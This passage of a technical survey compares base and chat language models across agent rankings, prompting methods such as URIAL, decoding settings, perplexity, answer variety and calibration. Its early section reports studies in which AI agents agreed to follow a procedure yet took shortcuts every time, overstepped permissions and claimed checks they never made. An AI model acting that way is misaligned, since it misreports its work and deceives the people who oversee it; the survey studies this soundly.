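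Such failures are so rare that close rankings are unreliable. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model had about 3,300. A model that failed in 2% of them, the rate Zhang found for overselling, would have about 67 failures and a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point either way. The index could distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 4% rate, but not from a 2.3% rate.

On 18 November, Arena revised its signal definitions again and introduced an overall Agent Arena Index. On 22 November, it listed separate rankings for alignment, task outcome, steering and tool use, as well as for kinds of work such as coding. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) drew on more than a million sessions and 69 models. Separate rankings let a reader see whether a model finishes the job but oversteps its permissions. Arena made three sets of changes in under two months, so a model's scores from the summer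 and from late November should not be read as a trend unless Arena has recalculated the older ones.

### Promising to follow a procedure

Sometimes the user cares about how the work is done as well as the result. An auditor may need someone to open every file individually, because a summary made by a script could miss the irregularity the audit is meant to find. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether models follow instructions of this kind. The models could use tools, and Shin compared what they said with the log of what they did:

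compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model agrees − share in which it complies

Claude Sonnet 4 was told to open each of fifty files with a reading tool and to use no scripts or other agents. It agreed in all ten sessions but took a shortcut in every one. None of the six models tested followed the instruction in any of the 60 sessions under the default conditions. A typical shortcut was to process all fifty files with a single command.

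The failure depended heavily on the task and the tools available. Models followed instructions to keep an audit trail 97% of the time, but instructions to mask private information only 4% of the time. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance with the file-reading instruction rose from zero to about 75%. The models could therefore follow the procedure, though they had little alternative without the shortcut. Elsewhere in the paper, Shin reports 0% compliance across 1,380 sessions covering five types of task. That is hard to reconcile with the 97% for audit trails, so the figures for individual tasks are safer to use.

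Nine people who saw only the models' text tried to identify the sessions in which the models had followed the instruction. They identified none of the 15, and barely agreed with each other (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Judge models identified 40% on average and 60% at best.

Shin argues that no observer, human or machine, could do this from text alone. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If *b* is what the model did, *y* is the text it wrote and *j* is a judgment based only on that text, then

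I(b; j) ≤ I(b; y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In words, a judge cannot extract more information about the model's behaviour than the text contains. The theorem does not establish that the text contains none. A report might mention details that only a careful reading of each file would turn up, and then a good judge could learn something from it. The case that text reveals little rests on the experiment with raters, which was small. It is still a good reason to keep the log, since the log settles the question directly.

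Shin also argues that such a gap is inevitable when reinforcement learning rewards a model's text and ignores its actions. This is plausible for models tuned on raters' preferences between written answers, because a promise looks equally good whether or not the model keeps it. But developers can also reward actions, such as by checking the log during training. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates may not apply to current agents. Arena found that models still claim to have made checks they never made, so the problem has probably not gone away.

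### Can a base model take these tests?

All the published checklist and session scores quoted above come from tuned models. None of the models that Arena added to its agent ranking between June and late October 2026 is labeled a base model.

A checklist would be the easiest of these tests to extend to base models. An evaluator could put a few example conversations before each request and grade both models in a matched pair against the same requirements. Long conversations are harder because a base model may write the user's next message as well as its own. Working sessions are harder still because the agent has to issue each command in an exact format, often more than a dozen times. Arena counts a malformed tool name as a hallucinated tool. A base model could fail on formatting before it started the task, and few volunteers would stay long enough to correct it.

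Even if someone ran such a test, some of the scores would be misleading. A base model that ignored the auditor and wrote a list of further questions would neither promise to open the files nor open them. Its compliance gap would be zero, far better than Claude Sonnet 4's 100 points, although it had done nothing for the auditor. It would also delete no files and make no false claims of success. These measures are meaningful only alongside a measure of whether the model did the work.

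Without base-model scores, these tests cannot show how much of a model's helpfulness comes from tuning. A model may need fewer corrections because its developers tuned it better, because it learned more in pretraining, or because it is larger. Comparing a model before and after a round of training comes closer to isolating the effect. Shin did this with supervised fine-tuning and found a large change in which tools the model chose, but the model still did not complete the procedure. Tuning may even cause part of the compliance gap, since it teaches models to agree politely to requests. Testing a base model and its tuned version with the same tools and example sessions could show whether tuning made the model better at doing what it agreed to do or only more likely to agree.

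## Base models given example conversations and better sampling settings

In the InstructGPT study, a prefix that took an hour to write closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and its tuned successor. Later researchers tried better prompts on newer models and closed between about a tenth of the gap and all of it, depending on the model, the benchmark and the number of turns.

### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

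*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) gives the main argument for expecting a prompt to work. It proposes the *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while tuning teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a good base model.

Researchers made the chat model LIMA by tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from online forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other chat models on 300 prompts. They rated its answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

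The result shows that a small, carefully chosen training set can produce an assistant people like. It is weaker evidence that the base model already had the necessary abilities, because the comparison did not include an untuned LLaMA. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objects that the hypothesis is vaguely worded and that the LIMA paper reports no benchmark tests.

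LIMA was fine-tuned on 1,000 single-turn examples, and in ten test conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model again with 30 dialogues added to those examples, and it failed on one of 46 turns. A model can't learn much about the world from 30 dialogues, so the base model probably already had most of what it needed to use earlier turns. A prompt with a few such dialogues might then work without any training.

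### URIAL: three examples and no training

Lin and colleagues tried this with a method called URIAL, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged. It works as follows:

1. The tester writes a system prompt, a general description placed before the conversation. Lin and colleagues adapted theirs from Llama 2's chat model. It describes an AI assistant that is helpful, polite, honest and harmless.
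2. The tester adds three questions with answers. The originals were about types of renewable energy, how a detective could get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money.
3. The tester rewrites the answers in the style of a chatbot. They open by warmly acknowledging the question, use a numbered list where it suits the topic, and end with a short summary. The answer about the friend offers sympathy and constructive suggestions, and explains what is wrong with the idea.
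4. The user's question follows in the same layout, and the base model continues the text with an answer.

The system prompt and examples take up 1,011 tokens. They are the same for every question, so a computer can process them once and reuse the result.

Lin and colleagues assembled a test set of 1,000 instructions called just-eval-instruct. Of these, 42% came from AlpacaEval, 30% from LIMA's test set and 8% from MT-Bench, and the remaining 20% were harmful or provocative requests. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the rest on safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

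| Base model | Question in a simple template | With URIAL | Official chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For Llama-2-7B, URIAL closed 91% of the gap. Nearly all of the remaining gap was in safety, where URIAL scored 4.29 and the chat model scored 5.00. On the other five qualities, URIAL averaged 4.34 and the chat model 4.36. Mistral-7B with URIAL beat its official chat model on all six qualities. The choice of examples hardly mattered for Mistral, which scored 4.64 with three different examples.

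The style of the answers mattered much more. Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 when the examples had plain answers. Lin and colleagues had modelled the restyled answers on those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they thought were better structured and more engaging. So although URIAL needs no training, it relies on a style produced by other developers' tuning. GPT-4, which judged the answers, may also favour those that imitate its own style, especially when scoring engagement. Lin and colleagues accept that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

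### The same method on MT-Bench

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared base models using URIAL with official chat models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10. Its URIAL prompt kept the renewable energy example, but the other two examples were a word problem and instructions for deep-frying a turkey. The table shows five of the nine pairs of models.

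| Pair | Turn 1, URIAL | Turn 1, chat | Turn 2, URIAL | Turn 2, chat | Average, URIAL | Average, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

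With URIAL, Mistral-7B-v0.1, the version that Lin and colleagues tested, still beats its chat model on the first turn but loses on the second. GPT-4's base model trails by one point on first turns and by almost four on second turns. Each URIAL example has only one question and one answer, so the base model has no follow-up to imitate.

URIAL also suits some base models better than others. Llama-3-70B scored lower with it than the older Llama-2-70B. GPT-4-Base scored 5.93 on the humanities questions, while Llama-2-7B scored 8.08 with the same method, though GPT-4's base model probably didn't know less about the humanities than a model with 7 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples may differ between models, and that Lin and colleagues had not chosen theirs with the newer models in mind. The 2.49-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4 may therefore reflect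 the prompt as much as the tuning. GPT-4 also graded its own answers in that comparison.

### Dividing up the gap for Mistral-7B-v0.2

For Mistral-7B-v0.2, Zhao and colleagues also scored the base model without any examples. It averaged 6.10, compared with 6.27 with URIAL and 7.64 for the chat model. The gap can be split into two parts:

chat − base = (URIAL − base) + (chat − URIAL)

1.54 = 0.17 + 1.37

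URIAL therefore closed 11% of the gap. Even that figure is uncertain, because GPT-4's grades vary from run to run. The base model's first-turn score without examples was 6.52 in one experiment and 6.61 in another.

The average gain was small because the score rose by 0.47 on the first turn but fell by 0.13 on the second. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried examples with follow-up questions, which GPT-4o wrote and answered.

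| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Average | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 6.52 | 5.68 | 6.10 | 0% |
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.27 | 11% |
| URIAL with a follow-up in each example | 7.18 | 5.68 | 6.43 | 21% |
| URIAL plus three other two-turn examples | 7.20 | 6.31 | 6.76 | 43% |
| Chat model | 8.06 | 7.21 | 7.64 | 100% |

The best prompt closed about four times as much of the gap as plain URIAL did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of prompt raised the average from 5.71 to 6.97, which is 55% of the way to the chat model's 8.00. Increasing the extra two-turn examples from three to six did not help either model.

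Examples made a larger difference on AlpacaEval, where every request has a single turn. Without examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 had a length-controlled win rate of 2.9%. One example raised it to 12.0%, and ten to 14.9%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.0% to 8.7% with one example and 15.1% with ten. These examples came from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, which is also AlpacaEval's judge and reference model. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving answers that resemble the judge's. URIAL's three examples gave Mistral a win rate of only 8.2%.

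### What the examples teach, and where they stop helping

Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of URIAL mattered by removing them. Removing the system prompt made no clear difference. Removing the questions and keeping only the three answers lowered Mistral's first-turn score only slightly, from 6.99 to 6.94. With only the questions, it scored 5.90, worse than with no examples.

Wrong answers lowered the score more. When each example question was paired with the answer to another, the score fell to 5.04. With answers from unrelated kinds of task, it fell to 4.13 with three examples and 1.50 with six, where the lowest possible score is 1. The base model evidently copies the style of the answers, but it also picks up the relation between question and answer when the prompt shows one.

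On MT-Bench, first-turn scores rose until the prompt contained between 10 and 30 SkillMix examples, then levelled off. Second-turn scores fell as the number of single-turn examples grew, and ended up lower than the base model's score with no examples. Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding more of them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best one raised the model's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples chosen the same way raised it to 7.81, close to the chat model's 8.27. However, they chose the examples by how well the model scored with them on MT-Bench's own questions. On AlpacaEval, the three additions raised the win rate by less than one point.

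Comparing prompting with supervised fine-tuning on the same data is a fairer test of what training adds. With up to 50 SkillMix examples, prompting and tuning gave Mistral almost the same first-turn scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. But tuning also improved second-turn scores, even though the SkillMix examples have only one turn, while the prompted models kept imitating one-turn answers.

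These results partly support the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. A few examples can supply much of the style that judges reward in a first reply. The support is weaker for follow-up questions, where even with the best prompts Mistral scored 0.90 points below its chat model and Llama-3.1-8B scored about one point below its own.

### Temperature and repetition

All of Zhao and colleagues' base-model scores above already benefit from the decoding settings. The team used the settings from URIAL's code, a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. MT-Bench normally has no repetition penalty and varies the temperature by type of question.

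Temperature *T* changes the model's probability *p* for each token *i* to

P(i) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token gets all the probability, so the model never draws an unlikely one.

Sampling temperature matters for base models because one bad token becomes part of the text that the model continues. Suppose a base model puts 0.5% of its probability at each step on tokens that would derail the answer. At a temperature of 1, the chance of drawing at least one in a 300-token answer is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78%. If tuning cuts the 0.5% to 0.02%, the chance falls to 6%. At a temperature of 0, neither model draws such a token unless it is the most likely one.

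Always taking the most likely token (temperature 0) can trap a base model in a loop. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had to leave out some models in Czech at temperature 0 because they repeated one sentence or paragraph indefinitely. A repetition penalty counters this by lowering the raw scores of repeated tokens before they are converted to probabilities. If a repeated token's score is positive, the usual method is to divide it by the penalty. For example, a repeated token with a score of 6.0 is 1.65 times as likely as a new one with a score of 5.5. A penalty of 1.15 reduces the repeated token's score to 5.2, making the new token more likely.

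With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns, against 7.00 with URIAL. Without examples, its score varied a lot with temperature. With URIAL, its score was similar at every setting except a temperature of 1 with no limit on unlikely tokens. The chat model did about equally well at every setting. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning reshapes a model's probabilities so that even fairly random sampling produces good text.

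Good settings and good examples therefore improve a base model's responses in some of the same ways, so how much each appears to help depends on which the tester adds first. At a temperature of 1, URIAL would probably raise Mistral's score by much more than 0.17 points, partly because the examples would make the model less sensitive to a poor setting.

A low temperature does not suit every model and task. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) found that a low temperature raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B's score on Math-500 from 49.8% to 62.8% but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 7.05% to 5.29%. Their alternative, *power sampling*, raises the probability of a whole answer to a power α, usually 4, instead of sharpening each token's distribution separately.

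To see the difference, suppose one opening has a 40% chance and leads to a single answer, while another has a 60% chance and splits evenly between two answers, each with a 30% chance overall. At a temperature of ¼, the openings are weighted by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so the second is chosen 84% of the time. Power sampling weights them by the complete answers they lead to, 0.4⁴ and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so the first is chosen 61% of the time because it leads to the most likely answer.

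Listing every possible answer is infeasible, so power sampling repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and usually keeps changes that make the whole more probable. On Math-500, this took almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 70.6% on Math-500 and 8.59% on AlpacaEval. A version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics scored 74.0% and 7.62%, respectively. That version was not a general chat model, so the AlpacaEval result doesn't show that better sampling can replace ordinary tuning. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that accurate power sampling helped only when the model was already reasonably suited to the task, and that picking the best of several ordinary samples often worked as well.

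### Matched pairs from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of prompted base models mostly cover narrower tasks than MT-Bench, but several used newer pairs of base and trained models. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* gave the base models no examples, only the first two tokens of each answer. For Olmo-3-7B, these were a full stop with line breaks and the word "Okay". Accuracy on Math-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. A similar opening raised Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, about level with its trained version.

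Longer answers alone did not explain the gain, since some other openings produced answers twice as long but scored below the base model with no cue. On these problems, much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from starting answers better. In Olmo, the training raised the probability of the useful opening from 14% to 65%.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same prompt with three solved examples and had them list all the acceptable answers to a question. When only the first line of output counted, the base model scored 0.384 and the chat model 0.374, where 1 is perfect. Under the study's main scoring, the chat model did best with its own template, at 0.417. On this task, identical prompts made the two models look equal partly because the format was unfamiliar to the chat model.

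### Base models that have already seen chat data

A good prompt may work on a recent base model because its developers have already trained it on similar text. Olmo 3's developers, for example, trained the base model on another 100 billion tokens in *midtraining*, a stage after the main pretraining. According to Ettinger and colleagues, 1.1% of these tokens came from the SFT data for Tülu 3, a chat model, and 5.0% from FLAN. At least another 6.5% was synthetic reasoning data. The Tülu share alone is about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 750,000 in LIMA's entire training set.

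NVIDIA also included synthetic SFT-style data in the pretraining of two recent models, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *EngGPT2* (2026) describes another model whose developers added a public NVIDIA dataset of this kind to improve instruction following and reasoning. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated much of that dataset, which includes MMLU-style questions.

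An experiment on Olmo-3-7B shows how strongly such data can affect a base model. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts in the model's midtraining data. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* replaced "okay" with "chicken", a word with no prior connection to mathematics, throughout a 10-billion-token sample and repeated midtraining. When made to begin its answers with "Chicken", the resulting model solved 37.2% of Math-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample.

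Chat data in pretraining may also explain why examples sometimes make a base model worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, but Liu and colleagues found that it averaged 23.8% when also given four solved examples. Its developers had pretrained it on data that included questions and answers generated by a chat model. Qwen3 base models also tend to write well-organised lists, while Llama 3 base models often loop or repeat the prompt, according to *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026).

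Even developers who add no chat data on purpose may collect chatbot text from the web. Milička and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama or Mistral, and regarded OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model. A small gap between a 2026 base model and its chat version could therefore mean that tuning adds little, or that much of the tuning happened before the developers saved the "base" model.

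### What a fair comparison has to report

A comparison should name the exact versions of the base and chat models and describe any instruction data in the base model's pretraining. Results for one version may not carry over to the next. With URIAL, Mistral-7B-v0.1 trailed its chat model by 0.18 points on MT-Bench, while v0.2 trailed its own chat model by 1.37.

The report also needs the full prompt for each model. Giving both models the same prompt can be unfair, since URIAL lowered the score of Mistral-7B-v0.2's chat model from 7.55 to 7.21. A good design is to run both the base and chat models with plain text and with the chat template, as *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) did. That study also tried 14 other wordings. Its main comparison used each model's usual format, and the other combinations showed how much the format mattered.

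Examples can influence the content of an answer as well as its form. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested what models associate with abstract concepts. Over half of the base models' outputs were unusable with one example, so the researchers used three. When they chose the two extra examples to emphasise one kind of association, the base models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points and the chat models' by 3 to 4. Testers should therefore try several sets of examples, and choose them using questions outside the final test.

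Testers should also report decoding settings, because a single shared temperature can favour the chat model, which does well at almost any setting. They could score both models at several temperatures, with and without a repetition penalty, and publish all the results. If they publish only each model's score at its best setting, they should choose that setting using a separate set of questions.

A *stopping rule* determines where the answer ends. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the base version of Olmo-3-7B wrote an average of 433 tokens and the chat version 31, with the same prompts and settings. If a model invents another question after its answer, a tester using URIAL's layout can cut the text at the heading that introduces the question. Keeping only the first line could remove the answer if a chat model opens with a greeting.

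Finally, papers should report scores for each turn separately, along with the number of turns in the example conversations. Given a prompt with no follow-up questions, GPT-4-Base scored 7.96 on first turns and 5.04 on second turns, a difference that its average of 6.50 does not show.

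## Measures that read the model's probabilities and the variety of its answers

Testers can also compare an aligned chat model with its base model by checking the probability each gives to a fixed text, or by asking each the same question many times and seeing how much the answers vary. Neither method requires deciding which answer is better. The base model does better on several of these measures.

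### Ranking the chat model's words under the base model

Before they designed URIAL, Lin and colleagues looked at which words tuning changes. Their method works as follows:

1. The chat model answers a question with greedy decoding.
2. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the question and everything the chat model has written so far.
3. The tester ranks all possible next tokens by the base model's probability and notes where the chat model's actual token comes.

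Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens written by Llama-2-7B's chat version ranked first under the base model, meaning the base model would have chosen the same token, and 92.2% ranked in the top three. Two other pairs, including Mistral-7B and its chat version, gave similar results.

Most of the tokens outside the base model's top three were stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about Chihuahuas, most of the factual tokens, including the breed's name, ranked first. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues take these results as direct support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

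The evidence supports the hypothesis's claim that knowledge comes from pretraining better than it supports the word "superficial". At every position the base model is continuing the chat model's text, so its own choices never affect what comes next. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of ranking first, the two models' greedy answers would stay identical for ten tokens only 8% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since the differences cluster at the start. Whether a user sees an ability the model had before tuning can therefore depend on a few opening tokens. Lin and colleagues report that the opening "Thank you for asking! The" was enough to make a base model answer fluently. Two opening tokens nearly doubled Olmo-3-7B's score on Math-500.

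Counting tokens also gives each one equal weight, even though "Sorry" may be one token in a hundred and can separate a refusal from instructions for something dangerous. Many other tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are easy for any competent model to predict. Ranking the tokens of a human-written answer under the same base model would show how much of the 77.7% comes from these easy tokens.

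### Which of two answers is more probable

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) used pairs of existing answers from RewardBench instead of a model's own answers. Each RewardBench prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. Li scored each answer by its average log-probability per token.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5 models scored the preferred answer higher in 5,120 pairs, using the same plain prompt for every model. Chance is 50%, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

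| Size | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61.5% (60.2–62.9) | 62.5% (61.2–63.8) |
| 1.5B | 66.5% (65.3–67.8) | 67.2% (65.8–68.5) |
| 3B | 69.3% (68.0–70.6) | 72.3% (71.1–73.5) |
| 7B | 72.6% (71.4–73.8) | 77.1% (75.9–78.2) |

The chat model does better at every size, but the intervals overlap for the two smallest pairs, so the evidence there is weak. A paired test might settle this, because both models scored the same answers. Size matters at least as much as tuning. The 7B base model did slightly better than the 3B chat model, so a score alone doesn't show whether a model is base or chat.

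The gap also depends on the prompt. Qwen's chat template widened it from 3.0 to 8.3 points for the 3B pair but hardly changed it for the 7B pair. Li warns that likelihood is not preference, since an answer can be more probable because of its length, layout or common phrasing. As on MMLU, a model can give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives and still be unlikely to write it, so base models can score fairly well on this measure and badly with human raters.

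### Why perplexity is a poor common yardstick

Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, comes from the same average. For a text with tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The measure seems ideal for comparing a matched pair because it needs no instructions, examples or grader.

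However, which model has the lower perplexity can depend on the choice of text. Pretraining lowers perplexity on ordinary documents, while tuning shifts the model towards the kind of answers an assistant writes. The base model therefore has an advantage on a news article, and the chat model has one on assistant replies.

Perplexity also depends on how concentrated a model's probabilities are, not only on how highly it ranks the right token. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 70% at nine positions and 10% at a tenth, for a perplexity of 1.74. If tuning raises the nine to 95% and lowers the tenth to 0.1%, perplexity worsens to 2.09, even if the right token keeps the same rank at all ten positions.

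Perplexity averages over every token, so an important mistake may barely change it. In a 100-token answer, cutting the probability of one token from 50% to 5% raises perplexity by only 2.3%, even if that token determines whether the answer says interest rates go up or down. Sharma and colleagues found that perplexity on scientific papers agreed well with a separate test of knowledge for base models but was unreliable for their chat versions.

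### Ten answers to the same question

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) uses the term in its title to mean a loss of variety in a model's answers rather than lower test scores. The base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B each answered 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times at temperature 1, and a program grouped similar answers into clusters. The ten answers to a question formed an average of 9.26 clusters for the base model and 3.58 for the chat model. All ten fell into a single cluster on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the chat model.

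The program compared answers by spelling rather than meaning. It listed the pairs of neighbouring characters in each answer and merged two answers if they shared at least 40% of all the pairs found in either. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share 15% and count as different answers, while "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Rome" share 64% and count as the same.

Other ways of clustering the chat model's answers gave quite different results. When Liu used language models that check whether two answers imply each other, the average number of clusters rose from 3.58 to between 4.7 and 5.4. Comparing embeddings, which represent a text's overall meaning as a list of numbers, produced fewer clusters. The chat model's answers formed a single cluster for 79% of all 790 TruthfulQA questions when compared by embeddings, and for 40% when compared by spelling.

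The number of clusters also depends on answer length. The main test limited answers to about 40 tokens. On 50 questions, the chat model's average rose from 3.02 clusters at that limit to 7.46 at 100 tokens and 8.30 at 200, partly because long answers rarely share enough of their spelling to be grouped together. The same effect could inflate the base model's count. If it gave the same answer ten times but followed it with ten different invented questions, the program might count ten clusters. Liu inspected some of the base model's answers and found them meaningful, which makes this less likely to explain the whole gap between the models.

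One of the paper's checks must contain an error. Liu reports that raising the required overlap from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the share of single-cluster questions from 28% to 55%. A stricter rule can only split clusters, so the share should have fallen or stayed the same. The main comparison applied one rule to both models, so its direction is credible, but the ratio of 9.26 to 3.58 is not an exact measure of lost variety.

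Nor is Qwen3-14B typical. Liu followed two other base models through their tuning, again counting clusters in ten answers.

| Base model | Before tuning | After SFT | After all tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (tuned into Zephyr) | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (tuned into Tülu 3) | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu attributes most of Zephyr's collapse in variety to DPO, its last training stage, but SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the drop in the number of clusters. Tülu 3 also went through DPO and ended with almost as much variety as its base model, so the loss depends on how developers tune a model.

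### How a slight preference becomes a fixed answer

The RLHF objective, with its reward *r* and its β penalty for drifting from the SFT model, helps explain why variety can fall. If training reached the exact optimum, the tuned model's probabilities would be

π(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write answers A and B, and A's reward is higher by 0.5. By the reward model's formula, 62% of raters would choose A. With β at 0.1, the value Liu gives for Zephyr, the odds of A become e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The tuned model would write A more than 99% of the time, although 38% of raters would prefer B. Developers stop training well before this point, as Zephyr's 8.01 clusters show, but training moves the model in this direction.

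### Random numbers and games

Some tasks need unpredictable answers. West and Potts asked Llama 3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 replies from each. The base models were not perfectly random, but they were far closer to it than the four tuned versions at each size, which strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, as people tend to, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

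Asking for ten numbers at once made the tuned models' choices look more even, because the models avoided repeating numbers. For every tuned model, the most common result was a list with no repeats. A random list has no repeats only about 0.15% of the time. Random lists most often have three repeats, and the base models' lists most often had three too.

West and Potts then had the models play games against a program that could read the models' probabilities. In rock paper scissors, the program countered the move the model was most likely to make. In hide and seek, it searched the one of seven hiding places that the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

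| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | +71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | +51.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT only | −21.3 | +6.2 |
| Tülu 3, fully tuned | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model was the hardest to exploit, though it still lost more rounds of rock paper scissors than it won. A chat model that can run code could avoid the problem by calling a random number generator. That would not help a user who asks for several drafts of a piece of writing and wants their content to differ.

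### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% should be correct. Testers usually sort answers into ten groups by confidence and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

The 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* used part of MMLU to compare GPT-4 before and after post-training. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match considerably worse. This result covered only one model, and OpenAI released neither version for others to examine, but studies of open models have since found the same pattern.

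In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six matched pairs of base and chat models on MMLU. They ran each chat model with the base model's plain prompt and again with its own template. Accuracy is in per cent and ECE in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat with template | ECE, base | ECE, chat with plain prompt | ECE, chat with template |
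|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Every chat model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. The average calibration error rose by 15.8 points, or by 13.1 points with the plain prompt. Asking the models to state their confidence in words or as a percentage did not remove the gap. Part of the problem was that chat models reported more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

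The same problem appears in written answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five matched pairs of base and chat models and measured confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens. Of the answers with at least 95% confidence, 2.6% to 3.9% were wrong for the base models and 10.5% to 25.6% for the chat models. A company that checked only low-confidence answers would miss many more errors with a chat model.

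Both the chat template and the changes to the models' weights increase confident errors. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the weights, but their figures don't support that. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 as a chat model with its template, and 108 as a chat model without it, so removing the template eliminated 85% of the increase. The figure was 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. Without the template, the chat models still made four to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models. The template may matter more here than on MMLU because the models wrote out their answers instead of choosing a letter.

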